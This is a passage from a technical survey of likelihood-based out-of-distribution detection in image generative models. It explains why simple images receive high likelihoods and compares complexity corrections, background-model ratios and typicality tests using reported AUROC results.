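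Error can also come from using a model family that doesn't contain the true distribution. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives a one-dimensional example where the best-fitting Gaussian peaks at 0, a value highly atypical of the data. This would happen with data clustered around −1 and 1, because the Gaussian has to cover both clusters and so puts its highest density in the gap between them.

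The two explanations disagree less than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues note that the 2019 paper by Nalisnick and colleagues is about the model's typical set, and that later writers applied the idea to the data. A model can give house numbers a high density but a negligible total probability, which puts them outside its typical set, and still be wrong to give them any probability. The explanations differ on whether a perfect model would do the same. No experiment on photographs can settle this directly, because nobody knows their true density. Certain energy-based models, which learn an unnormalised density, do give these OOD images lower likelihoods, so the reversal is not inevitable. Wang and colleagues reply that the densities such models give away from the training data can be inaccurate.

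If estimation error is the cause, we might expect better models to reduce it, but there is little sign of this so far. Glow's AUROC on CIFAR-10 and SVHN was 0.088 in 2020, and the flow-matching model's was 0.105 in 2026. Schirrmeister and colleagues' fully connected Glow became both a better detector and a worse density model. These results don't refute Zhang and colleagues, because the measures by which models have improved are barely sensitive to this error. But estimation error alone does not explain why the misplaced density falls on smooth images, and the evidence on local statistics offers by far the best available explanation.

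### Low intrinsic dimension

Kamkari and colleagues (2024) explain geometrically how a region can have high density but negligible probability. In Bomatter and colleagues' summary, some OOD images lie on low-dimensional surfaces that hold almost no probability mass, even though the density there may be high. The local intrinsic dimension at a point is roughly the number of independent directions in which one can move without leaving the region where the model places its density. A sheet of paper, for example, has three dimensions on close inspection, but its local intrinsic dimension is about two.

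Narrowing a region by a factor of 1,024 in one direction, while keeping its probability the same, raises its log-density by 10 bits. Doing this in 330 directions raises it by 3,300 bits, about the size of the gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10. A thin region could therefore hold far less probability than a wider one and still have a much higher density.

This explanation fits the local statistics. In a smooth image most pixels depend closely on their neighbours, so there are few ways to vary the image and keep it smooth. It also shares a premise with the typical-set account, that density is a poor guide to probability unless volume is also considered, and adds intrinsic dimension, which we can estimate for a single image. Kamkari and colleagues propose combining the likelihood with this estimate to flag images with high density and low intrinsic dimension. For a normalising flow, the estimate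 requires the full Jacobian. According to Bomatter and colleagues, this is feasible for Glow but requires far too much computation for modern flow-matching models.

Diffusion models learn to turn noise into images by removing the noise in steps. Bomatter and colleagues describe a detection method for these models, by Heng and colleagues (2024), that relies on the model mapping even OOD images approximately to ordinary noise. Where that holds, the latent term carries little information about where an image came from, and a detector has to use the path between the image and the noise instead. Bomatter and colleagues report the opposite for their own flow. Its latent vectors kept visible traces of many house numbers, such as chessboard patterns, that were not reflected in the likelihood.

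### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh argue that even a perfect density cannot guarantee detection, because its values depend on the coordinates used to represent the input. By the change-of-variables formula, a smooth one-to-one change of coordinates multiplies the density by a factor that can vary from image to image, so it can change which images score higher.

Suppose a brightness $x$ between 0 and 1 has density $2x$. Dark values have the lowest density, so a rule that flags low density flags them first. If we record the same measurement as $y = x^3$, we can still recover $x$ exactly, but the density of $y$ is $2x/(3x^2) = 2/(3x)$. This is highest for dark values, so the same rule now flags bright values first. With $y = x^2$, the density is 1 everywhere and the rule can't rank the inputs at all. The source and the information are the same in all three cases, and each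 density is exactly correct. Real image formats involve this kind of choice, because the stored value of a pixel is usually a nonlinear function of the amount of light.

Because density depends on the choice of coordinates, even a perfect density is not guaranteed to separate familiar images from foreign ones. But if Zhang and colleagues are right that the sources do not overlap, a perfect density would separate them in any smooth coordinates, since a density of zero stays zero. The choice of coordinates also doesn't explain why models of CIFAR-10 assign higher likelihoods to house numbers. PixelCNN shows the same reversal, even though it gives each 8-bit image a probability, which relabelling the 256 levels would leave unchanged.

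Zhang and colleagues prove that in any coordinates, outside degenerate cases, a score that reduces an image to one number does no better than guessing at distinguishing the in-distribution source from some other source. For example, if one source produces eight images with probability 1/8 each and another always produces the same one of the eight, a score computed from the first source's probabilities has the same value for both and can do no better than guessing. The designer therefore has to choose which OOD sources matter. If the designer describes those sources with a second density $g$, the best score for distinguishing $g$ from $p$ is the ratio $g(x)/p(x)$. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same.

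## Correcting the likelihood for how complex the input is

The ratio $g(x)/p(x)$ needs a second density $g$, and training one normally requires deciding which out-of-distribution sources to expect. Serrà and colleagues instead take $g$ from an ordinary file compressor. They start from the premise that a density model's code length for an image depends mostly on how easily the image compresses, and much less on the model's training data. Subtracting the compressed length from the model's code length should leave the part that depends on the training data.

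### How closely likelihood follows compressed length

Serrà and colleagues trained PixelCNN++ and Glow on CIFAR-10 and scored twelve image collections, all resized to 32 × 32 pixels with three colour channels. Under PixelCNN++, plainer images tended to have higher average likelihoods. Images of a single colour ranked highest, followed by handwritten characters, MNIST digits, FashionMNIST clothing and SVHN house numbers. CIFAR-10 itself ranked sixth, followed by CIFAR-100, two sets of faces, Tiny ImageNet, photographs of traffic signs and, last, random noise.

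To vary complexity directly, Serrà and colleagues took images of random noise and replaced each block of $k \times k$ pixels with its average, for $k$ = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. An image has 3,072 independent values at $k = 1$, 48 at $k = 8$, and three at $k = 32$, where it is a single colour. The likelihood under the Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 rose steadily as the blocks grew. Because only the block size changed, they conclude that complexity has a major effect on the likelihood.

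However, averaging also reduces contrast. The original noise values have a standard deviation of about 74 pixel levels, while averages of 1,024 of them have one of about 2.3, so at $k = 32$ every image is close to mid-grey. Nalisnick and colleagues had already found that moving an image towards mid-grey raises its likelihood, so the lower contrast could explain the result as well as the lower complexity. The uniform-colour images help to separate the two effects, because their colours come from the whole range and need not be near grey. Glow still almost always gives them higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 photographs, with an AUROC of 0.024, so low contrast around mid-grey can't be the whole explanation.

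Across all the collections, the correlation between compressed length and log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10, depending on the model and the compressor, and between −0.75 and −0.78 for models trained on FashionMNIST. A linear fit on compressed length therefore accounts for 81–92% of the variance in log-likelihood for the CIFAR-10 models and 56–61% for the FashionMNIST models (the squared correlations). Including extreme sets such as random noise and uniform colours can raise a correlation, so these figures are weak evidence of a relationship within one collection. But Bomatter and colleagues also found a strong relationship between likelihood and PNG file size on CIFAR-10 images alone, using a flow trained on CIFAR-10.

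We can also use compressed length alone as an OOD score, without a density model. With CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD, its AUROC is 0.077, compared with 0.083 for Glow's negative log-likelihood. The two scores therefore fail in almost the same way, although only Glow was trained on CIFAR-10 images (45,000 of them).

The two scores differ on some collections. Traffic signs tend to compress better than CIFAR-10 photographs (AUROC 0.356 for compressed length), but Glow tends to give them lower likelihoods (AUROC 0.609). CelebA faces show the same pattern, with AUROCs of 0.414 and 0.621. In these cases the likelihood contains information about the training data that the compressed length lacks, and that a correction could recover.

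### What a compressor measures

A decompressor together with a compressed file is one program that outputs the image. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$, the length of the shortest such program, therefore satisfies

$$K(x) \le |C(x)| + c,$$

where $|C(x)|$ is the length of the compressed file in bits and $c$ is the length of the decompressor. Since $c$ is the same for every image, it makes no difference when we compare images.

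The bound is useful because no program can compute $K$ for every input. If one could, a short program could use it to find the first string whose complexity exceeds a billion bits, and then print that string. But the short program would then describe the string in far fewer than a billion bits, which contradicts the string's complexity.

The compressed length can be much larger than the Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$. A computer usually makes a "random" image from a short program and a short seed, so $K(x)$ is low, but PNG can hardly shrink the image. This gap doesn't matter much here, because a density model trained on photographs wouldn't learn that program either. For the correction to work, the compressor needs to use the same general regularities as the density model.

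PNG comes fairly close to this. It predicts each value from neighbouring values to the left and above, then compresses the prediction errors. The likelihoods of deep models also depend heavily on how well pixels can be predicted from their neighbours, which would explain the strong correlation. Serrà and colleagues also tried two newer lossless formats, JPEG2000 and FLIF. For each format, they left out the file header and divided the compressed length by the number of values $d$ to get the input complexity $L(x) = |C(x)|/d$.

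### The score as a likelihood ratio

The complexity-corrected score is

$$S(x) = -\frac{1}{d}\log_2 p(x) - L(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the density model's probability for the image, up to discretisation. A high score means that the density model needs many bits for an image that the compressor can describe in few.

The subtraction is a likelihood ratio because every lossless code implies a probability model. Suppose a code represents four possible inputs as 0, 10, 110 and 111. The codes have lengths 1, 2, 3 and 3, which correspond to probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. These add up to 1. For any code in which no codeword is the start of another, the implied probabilities add up to at most 1, a result known as Kraft's inequality. A compressor that produces $dL(x)$ bits therefore implies a probability $g(x) = 2^{-dL(x)}$, and

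$$\log_2 \frac{g(x)}{p(x)} = -dL(x) - \log_2 p(x) = d\,S(x).$$

When Serrà and colleagues set the cut-off at zero, they assume that the trained model and the compressor have equal prior probability. This assumption hardly matters for an image with 3,072 values. Making the compressor a thousand times less probable than the model would move the cut-off from 0 to only $\log_2(1000)/3072$, or about 0.003 bits per dimension.

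The following invented numbers illustrate how the correction treats simple and complex images. The density model was trained on photographs of animals, and all lengths are in bits per dimension.

| Image | Model's code length | Compressed length | $S(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog | 3.4 | 4.3 | −0.9 |
| Plain road sign | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Dense foreign texture | 6.5 | 6.2 | 0.3 |

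By likelihood alone, the road sign looks the most familiar of the three, because it has the shortest code under the model. But the general compressor encodes the sign in even fewer bits, so the sign's corrected score is positive. The texture takes many bits to encode with either, and slightly more with the model. The model's training gave it an advantage only on the dog's features, so only the dog scores below zero.

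Real out-of-distribution images can score below zero, because a deep model learns a lot about images in general and may compress even unfamiliar ones better than PNG. In the experiments of Nalisnick and colleagues, the CIFAR-10 Glow needed an average of 2.389 bits per dimension for house-number images. The average corrected score of these images is positive only if the compressor needs fewer bits than that. If it needs more, the natural cut-off at zero will accept many house numbers even when $S$ ranks them correctly. Serrà and colleagues evaluated the ranking but did not test this cut-off.

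The identity from the previous section also shows what the correction removes. Averaged over images from a source $q$, the model's code length is $H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ and the compressor's is $H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,g)$, so

$$\mathbb{E}_q[S(x)] = \frac{1}{d}\Big[\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,g)\Big].$$

The entropy $H(q)$, whose difference between sources caused the reversal, cancels. This leaves the number of bits the density model uses beyond the entropy, minus the number the compressor uses beyond it. If the compressor's excess bits per value were the same on every source, $S$ would rank sources by how badly the model fits them, as an OOD detector should. But real compressors work better on some kinds of image than others, which lowers $S$ more for the kinds they compress less efficiently.

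### Results with Glow

The table gives AUROCs from Serrà and colleagues for Glow trained on CIFAR-10, before and after the correction with each compressor.

| OOD | Likelihood | $S$, PNG | $S$, JPEG2000 | $S$, FLIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform colours | 0.024 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MNIST | 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.787 | 0.974 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.683 | 0.757 | 0.736 |
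| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.794 | 0.701 | 0.863 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.663 | 0.710 | 0.875 | 0.716 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.953 | 0.955 | 0.931 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The correction fixes the worst failures. Detection of uniform colours and MNIST digits goes from almost completely reversed to nearly perfect, and the score for SVHN rises to between 0.787 and 0.974. Detection of traffic signs and faces also improves, even though their likelihoods were not reversed. The correction requires one density model and one compression per image, with no OOD examples and no numerical settings to tune.

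CIFAR-100 remains difficult to distinguish from CIFAR-10 after the correction. With PixelCNN++ and FLIF, the AUROC rises only from 0.526 to 0.535. The photographs in the two datasets are about equally complex (compressed length alone gives an AUROC of 0.483), so differences in complexity had little effect on the uncorrected likelihoods. For Tiny ImageNet, the correction lowers the AUROC from 0.642 to 0.589. Some classes in CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet also overlap with CIFAR-10's, so not all of their images are semantically new.

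Even Glow's AUROC of 0.736 for CIFAR-100 is probably too high. The ID scores came from the training images, and even unseen CIFAR-10 images get an AUROC of 0.618 against those. If the scores in all three groups are roughly normal with equal spread, the AUROC for CIFAR-100 against unseen CIFAR-10 images would be about 0.63. The same adjustment would lower SVHN's 0.950 to about 0.91, which matters much less.

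The choice of compressor makes a large difference. JPEG2000 gives the best result for SVHN and Tiny ImageNet but the worst for CelebA. With Glow trained on FashionMNIST and MNIST as OOD, the AUROC is 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493, about chance, with JPEG2000. Serrà and colleagues describe $S$ as parameter-free and suggest that better compressors tend to give better detection. But the compressor still has to be chosen, and a designer without OOD data can't use detection results to choose it. Serrà and colleagues also tried taking the shortest of several compressed lengths for each image, which gives a tighter bound on Kolmogorov complexity. This changed little because FLIF almost always produced the shortest file.

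They also report better detection with larger models. Across three increasing sizes of Glow, the AUROC for SVHN rises from 0.765 to 0.783 to 0.950. All three figures are labelled PNG, but elsewhere they report 0.950 for the largest model with FLIF and 0.787 with PNG. If the smaller models did use PNG, nearly all of the last improvement came from changing the compressor rather than enlarging the model.

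### Re-tests with other density models

Bomatter and colleagues repeated the test with flow-matching models and PNG compression. They trained a separate model on each of CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA, and computed the ID scores on images the model had not seen. They shrank CelebA to 32 × 32 pixels rather than enlarging the other sets, because enlarging an image blurs it and can make detection trivial. Heng and colleagues had found that one diffusion-based detector's AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CelebA was 0.999 when the smaller images were enlarged and 0.502 when the larger ones were shrunk.

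*Resultant* reports a similar test with a VAE and PNG. The table combines the two sets of results.

| ID | OOD | Flow, likelihood | Flow, corrected | VAE, likelihood | VAE, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.782 | 0.249 | 0.757 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.615 | 0.572 | 0.507 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.729 | 0.999 | 0.993 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.884 | – | – |
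| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.224 | 0.278 | 0.759 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.077 | – | – |

The three experiments give similar results on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the pair that made the problem famous. With PNG as the compressor, the corrected AUROC is 0.787 for Glow, 0.782 for flow matching and 0.757 for the VAE. The correction clearly helps on this pair with all three density models, but the widely quoted AUROC of 0.950 depends on using FLIF instead of PNG.

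The results for the other pairs are less encouraging. For the flow trained on SVHN, likelihood alone detected out-of-distribution inputs almost perfectly, and the correction made detection much worse. For the flow trained on CelebA, the corrected score usually ranks CIFAR-10 photographs and SVHN house numbers as more familiar than faces. Serrà and colleagues trained only on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, so their experiments could not have revealed these failures.

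### When the correction helps

*Resultant* gives a simple condition for when subtracting the complexity should help. Consider the average score of the OOD images minus that of the ID images, which a good score makes large and positive. Subtracting $L$ changes this gap by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[L(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}[L(x)].$$

The correction therefore widens the gap when the ID images are the more complex ones and narrows it when they are the simpler ones. (*Resultant* writes the score with the opposite sign, which leaves the condition unchanged.)

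In the measurements by Serrà and colleagues, SVHN is much simpler than CIFAR-10, and CelebA is slightly simpler than CIFAR-10. Given that order, the condition correctly predicts the direction of five of the six changes for the flow-matching models. The correction helps a CIFAR-10 model when either of the other collections is OOD, and hurts an SVHN model when either of the others is OOD. It also hurts when CelebA is ID and CIFAR-10 is OOD, where the AUROC falls from 0.728 to 0.224.

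The condition gives the direction of a change but not its size. For SVHN against CIFAR-10, the flow's AUROC falls by 0.251 and the VAE's by only 0.006. If the likelihoods of two datasets are far enough apart, the correction can narrow the gap without making the scores overlap much.

The weight on the complexity term also matters. Subtracting $L$ removes the effect of complexity only if the model's code grows by one bit for every extra bit of compressed length. If it grows by 0.7 bits, because a deep model finds structure in complex images that PNG misses, then $S$ falls by 0.3 bits for each extra bit of complexity, and complex out-of-distribution images look more in-distribution than they should. This would hurt detection most for a model trained on simple images, such as house numbers. A strong correlation between code length and compressed length doesn't rule this out, because correlation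 measures how closely the points follow a line, not how steep the line is.

#### The CelebA results

CelebA against SVHN is the exception. Faces are more complex than house numbers, so the correction should help, but the AUROC fell from 0.179 to 0.077. One possible reason is that the condition concerns average scores, while the AUROC also depends on their spread. Code length and compressed length vary together, so subtracting one from the other can greatly reduce the spread. If the scores were roughly normal, the AUROC would fall by this much if the correction halved their spread and shrank the gap between the averages by 22%, even though a smaller gap is an improvement.

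A further check makes the CelebA figures look stranger. An image's compressed length doesn't depend on the density model, so switching models changes the average of $S$ only through the model's code length. Training on faces instead of CIFAR-10 should shorten the code for faces relative to that for CIFAR-10 photographs. Faces should therefore look less out-of-distribution, relative to those photographs, under the CelebA model than under the CIFAR-10 model.

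The corrected scores from Bomatter and colleagues show the opposite. A random face scores higher than a random CIFAR-10 photograph 61.5% of the time under the model trained on CIFAR-10, and 77.6% of the time under the model trained on CelebA faces. A random face also scores higher than a random house number 88.4% of the time under the SVHN model and 92.3% of the time under the CelebA model. This could happen if the scores were much less spread out under the CelebA model, but it could also come from a calculation error. Bomatter and colleagues offer no explanation, so the CelebA failures need to be independently reproduced before anyone generalizes from them. The losses for the SVHN model don't have this problem.

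The VAE results are another reason for caution, because the correction's effect depended on the model as well as the datasets. With CelebA as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, the correction raised the VAE's AUROC from 0.278 to 0.759 but lowered the flow's from 0.728 to 0.224. With CIFAR-10 as ID and CelebA as OOD, it lowered the VAE's AUROC and raised the flow's. The models differed even before the correction. When CelebA was ID, the VAE usually gave higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images, while the flow usually gave higher likelihoods to CelebA images.

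Both sets of results fit the condition if CelebA was the more complex dataset in the VAE experiment and the simpler one in the flow experiment. Differences in cropping or resizing could have caused this, since shrinking a detailed photograph leaves more variation per pixel and enlarging a small one makes it smoother. If so, whether the correction helps depends on how the images were processed, even when the datasets are nominally the same.

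### A correction that also penalises complex images

*Resultant* changes the complexity term so that it should no longer hurt when the ID images are simple. Its main version doesn't use file length. It breaks each image into a sum of simple patterns, using a singular value decomposition, and counts how many patterns it needs to reconstruct the image to a fixed accuracy. With $n$ the count for a test image and $n_{\text{ID}}$ a reference count for the training collection, the complexity term is

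$$C(x) = \begin{cases} n/n_{\text{ID}} & \text{if } n < n_{\text{ID}},\\ 2 - n/n_{\text{ID}} & \text{if } n \ge n_{\text{ID}}. \end{cases}$$

The OOD score is then the negative log-likelihood minus a constant times $C(x)$. The constant makes the subtracted term about as large, on average, as the code length of an ID image. If $n_{\text{ID}} = 20$, an image that needs 20 patterns gets the largest possible deduction, and images that need 10 or 30 get half of it. Unusually low or high complexity therefore counts as evidence that an image is OOD.

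With the VAE, this score keeps the AUROC of 0.999 for SVHN against CIFAR-10 and raises CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.249 to 0.878, compared with 0.757 for the PNG correction. For CIFAR-10 against CelebA, it reaches 0.690, while the PNG correction reaches 0.507. But for FashionMNIST against MNIST, it reaches only 0.341, compared with 0.990 for PNG. The full detector in *Resultant* raises this 0.341 to 0.992 by also changing the VAE's prior, which is the assumed distribution of its latent codes.

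The new term relies on ID images having a typical complexity. If the ID set mixes very plain and very busy images, its own images will lose much of the deduction, while OOD images close to the reference count will receive all of it. The formula therefore makes harm less likely but does not rule it out.

### Estimating complexity without a compressor

Some kinds of data may have no suitable compressor. Serrà and colleagues expect lossless compressors for audio and text to work as PNG does for images, while Bomatter and colleagues consider the need for a compressor a serious limitation outside the standard kinds of data. Even when a compressor exists, the compressed length may reflect irrelevant properties of the input. A lossless compressor for EEG, a recording of electrical activity from the scalp, has to store the sensor noise exactly, so the compressed length may depend as much on electrode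 quality as on brain activity. A molecule written as text usually has several valid spellings, which may compress to different lengths.

*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Goodier and Campbell, 2023) takes the complexity estimate from the density model itself. The diffusion model adds noise to an image at one of 1,000 levels, and a network predicts the noise. The prediction error, averaged over all levels, estimates the negative log-likelihood. At low levels, the noise is so faint that it can be mistaken for texture in a busy image, but it is easy to predict on a plain background, even if the image is out-of-distribution. The error at these levels therefore depends heavily on the image's complexity.

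Let $\mathcal{L}^{<T}$ be the average error over all $T$ levels and $\mathcal{L}^{<k}$ the average over the lowest $k$. With the sign turned so that high means OOD, their score is

$$\mathcal{L}^{<T}(x) - \mathcal{L}^{<k}(x).$$

This has the same form as $S$, with the low-noise error in place of compressed length. Goodier and Campbell also weight the errors by $0.5 + t/T$, where $t$ is the noise level, so errors at the strongest noise count three times as much as errors at the weakest. The weights reduce the influence of complexity even before the subtraction. To score one image, Goodier and Campbell use 100 evenly spaced noise levels, plus repeated passes to get enough samples at the low levels.

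Goodier and Campbell tested the score on 1,000 images from each test set. For FashionMNIST against MNIST, the weighted error alone gave an AUROC of 0.784. Subtracting the low-noise part raised it to 0.985 when that part covered half the levels, and to 1.000 when it covered a third or less. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC rose from 0.941 to between 0.947 and 0.964. They chose the best value of $k$ on the same test pairs, but the results vary so little with $k$ that this choice can't have inflated them much.

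The CIFAR-10 result is harder to interpret. Its uncorrected AUROC of 0.941 is very different from the reversals in other density models. It also conflicts with Goodier and Campbell's plot of average errors, in which CIFAR-10 has a higher error than SVHN at every noise level, which should normally give an AUROC below 0.5. The FashionMNIST result is more convincing evidence that the subtraction works. In both pairs, however, the ID images are more complex than the OOD images, which favours a complexity correction, and Goodier and Campbell report no corrected scores for the reverse pairs.

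### Using complexity to save computation

An image's complexity can also determine how much computation to use on it, without directly affecting the score. In *MOOD*, Lin, Dutta Roy and Li (2021) use a classifier with five exits, points along the network where it can stop and return an answer. They reasoned that a few early layers are enough to recognise an easy out-of-distribution image, such as a grey digit given to a classifier of colour photographs, while a harder one may need the whole network.

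Their method compresses the image with a format such as PNG and divides the length by the largest length found among ID images. With $k$ exits and a normalised length $L_{\text{norm}}$, it uses exit

$$I(x) = \min\big(\lceil k\,L_{\text{norm}}(x)\rceil,\; k\big).$$

With five exits, an image with a normalised length of 0.35 leaves at exit 2, and any image above 0.8 goes through the whole network. Lin and colleagues use a score based on the classifier's logits at the chosen exit to decide whether the image is OOD. Typical scores differ between exits, so they subtract the average ID score at each exit, which lets them use one threshold throughout.

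By stopping early, the method reduced computation by 22% on average across ten OOD collections, and by 71% for the collection with the largest saving. This did not make detection worse. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the average AUROC was 0.913, compared with 0.905 for the unadjusted logit score at the last exit, and FPR95 fell from 0.336 to 0.281. For CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 0.850 instead of 0.845.

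Lin and colleagues also compare their method with the complexity-corrected score, using models trained on CIFAR-10. Their method has an AUROC of 0.96 on SVHN, 0.84 on CIFAR-100 and 0.88 on CelebA, compared with 0.95, 0.74 and 0.86 for the correction with Glow and FLIF. By their count, Glow needs about 50 times as much computation per image. Their method uses a classifier, which has the advantage of being trained with class labels. Its largest lead is on CIFAR-100, where the OOD images differ from the training data mainly in the objects they show.

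## Other corrections: background models, typicality, ensembles and latent-noise tests

The second density $g$ in the ratio $g(x)/p(x)$ can come from a compressor or from a second trained model. Other methods drop the ratio and measure how typical an input's likelihood is, how closely several models agree on that likelihood, or how closely the input resembles noise after a flow has transformed it. The methods differ in what they need beyond one density model and some unlabelled in-distribution data.

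| Method | What raises the OOD score | Extra requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Background-model ratio | A model trained on damaged data predicts the input almost as well | A second model, and OOD-like data to choose its settings |
| Typicality test | The likelihood is unusually low or unusually high | None, but the test is much stronger on batches |
| WAIC | The average likelihood is low, or the models disagree | Several models, usually five in all |
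| Density of States Estimation | Several statistics of the model take rare values | None |
| Signal in the Noise | The latent vector does not look like random noise | None, but the model must be a flow |

### A second model for the background

In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) began with a problem in genetics. A classifier can assign a DNA fragment to a known genus of bacteria, but they cite estimates that 60–80% of genomic sequences belong to bacteria not yet identified. They trained an LSTM, a network that predicts each letter of a sequence from the letters before it, on 250-letter fragments from ten genera. They used 60 genera discovered after 2016 as OOD data. The negative log-likelihood gave an AUROC of only 0.626.

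The likelihood depended heavily on a fragment's GC-content, the share of its letters that are G or C. GC-content ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria, and a foreign fragment could get a high likelihood from its GC-content alone. Ren and colleagues found a similar effect in a PixelCNN++ trained on FashionMNIST, where the log-likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with the proportion of black pixels.

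They therefore treat an input as a mixture of background positions $x_B$ and semantic positions $x_S$, which carry the patterns specific to the training data. If the two parts are independent, $p(x) = p(x_B)\,p(x_S)$. Since nobody has marked which positions are which, they train a second model, $p_0$, on damaged copies of the training data. To make a copy, they replace each letter or pixel value with a random one with probability $\mu$. This breaks up long patterns but barely changes the overall statistics. At $\mu = 0.1$, for example, a GC-content of 60% moves to about 59%. With the sign turned so that high means OOD, the score is

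$$S(x) = \log p_0(x) - \log p(x) = \sum_i \log \frac{p_0(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})}{p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})}.$$

Suppose the main model gives a black background pixel a probability of 0.99 and the background model gives it 0.98. That pixel lowers the score by 0.015 bits, so 600 of them lower it by 9 bits. At the edge of a sleeve, the main model might give the correct value a probability of 0.5 and the background model 0.05. Each such pixel lowers the score by 3.3 bits, so three of them lower it by more than all 600 background pixels.

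The ratio raised the AUROC for FashionMNIST against MNIST from 0.089 to 0.994, and for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.095 to 0.931. On the DNA fragments it reached 0.755, compared with 0.695 for an ensemble of 20 classifiers. Detection was harder for genera genetically close to the training classes. For *Lelliottia*, one of the closest, the ratio was barely better than chance (0.535), while the classifier ensemble reached 0.866.

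The method requires choosing $\mu$ and $\lambda$, the strength of a penalty on large network weights that also keeps the background model from learning too much detail. If both are too small, the two models are nearly the same and the ratio carries no signal. On the DNA data, $\mu = 0.01$ without a penalty gave a validation AUROC of 0.551. If both are too large, the background model fails to learn even the background.

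Ren and colleagues chose the settings using OOD data from a different source than the test data: genera discovered between 2011 and 2016, greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 images, and NotMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces. They also tried choosing them without such data, by treating slightly mutated training inputs as OOD. For DNA, this gave the same settings as the real OOD genera. For FashionMNIST, it gave $\mu = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 100$, with an AUROC of 0.958 on MNIST.

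They conclude that the settings are easy to tune, but their own NotMNIST results cast doubt on this. With the settings chosen using mutated images, the AUROC on NotMNIST was 0.414, worse than guessing, and the best of the nine combinations they tried reached only 0.798. A designer with no OOD data would therefore have built a detector that catches digits but tends to rate letters as more in-distribution than the clothing it was trained on. The results also depend on details of training. Rescaling the pixel values before they enter the network lowered the AUROC on MNIST from 0.994 to 0.936.

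The method's main assumption is that both models predict the background equally well, so that it cancels. The score then loses any evidence the background contained. It would miss a fragment that differs from the training data only in its GC-content, or a photograph whose only unusual feature is its plain backdrop.

### Likelihoods that are too high as well as too low

If foreign images can have unusually high likelihoods, the simplest remedy is to flag those as well. The typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues follows from their view that in-distribution inputs lie in the model's typical set. For a batch of $M$ inputs, the score is the distance between the batch's average negative log-likelihood and a reference value $\hat H$:

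$$S(x_1, \dots, x_M) = \left|\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) \;-\; \hat H\,\right|.$$

By the definition of a typical set, $\hat H$ should be the entropy of the model, which can be estimated from images the model generates. With this estimate and a Glow trained on FashionMNIST, the test detected no batches of 25 NotMNIST letters. It detected all of them when $\hat H$ was instead the average negative log-likelihood of the training images. The version of the test that works therefore compares new inputs with the training data, and only loosely with the model's own typical set.

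To set the threshold, Nalisnick and colleagues draw 50 batches of size $M$ from held-out ID images, score each batch, and take the 99th percentile of the scores. The table shows the share of OOD batches that the test detected at this threshold. The test wrongly flagged at most 2% of ID batches.

| Glow trained on | OOD data | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
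| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

Larger batches help because averaging $M$ independent log-likelihoods divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{M}$ but leaves the gap between the ID and OOD means unchanged. Suppose ID and OOD log-likelihoods are both normal with the same standard deviation, and the OOD mean is 1.5 standard deviations above the ID mean. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the test detects 14% of single OOD inputs, 32% of pairs and 98% of batches of ten.

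A batch test is useful only if all the inputs in the batch share a source. One foreign image among 24 familiar ones hardly moves the average, and a batch that mixes very plain and very busy foreign images can have an ordinary average. Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, object that most applications need a separate decision for each input, and that the test gets noticeably worse as the batch shrinks to one.

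Even large batches don't help the typicality test when two sources have the same average likelihood. With a Glow trained on CelebA, the average likelihood of CIFAR-10 photographs was closer to that of the training faces than the average for unseen faces was. With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test caught only about 20% of batches of 150 images from CIFAR-100. This is better explained by the almost complete overlap between the two sets' likelihoods, which the AUROC of 0.517 in Schirrmeister and colleagues' experiment indicates. Nalisnick and colleagues attributed it to CIFAR-10 being a subset of CIFAR-100, but the two sets have different classes. The results also depend on the model. A VAE trained on FashionMNIST caught 99% of NotMNIST batches of two images, while a PixelCNN trained on the same images caught 1% of batches of 25.

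Bomatter and colleagues ran the test on single images using their flow-matching models. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, it reached an AUROC of 0.790 on SVHN but only 0.421 on CelebA. The AUROC of this two-sided test falls below 0.5 when the OOD likelihoods have about the same average as the ID ones but are less spread out, because OOD images then tend to lie closer to the average than ID images. If both sets of likelihoods were normal with the same mean, a standard deviation 22% smaller for CelebA would produce an AUROC of 0.421.

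### WAIC: disagreement within an ensemble

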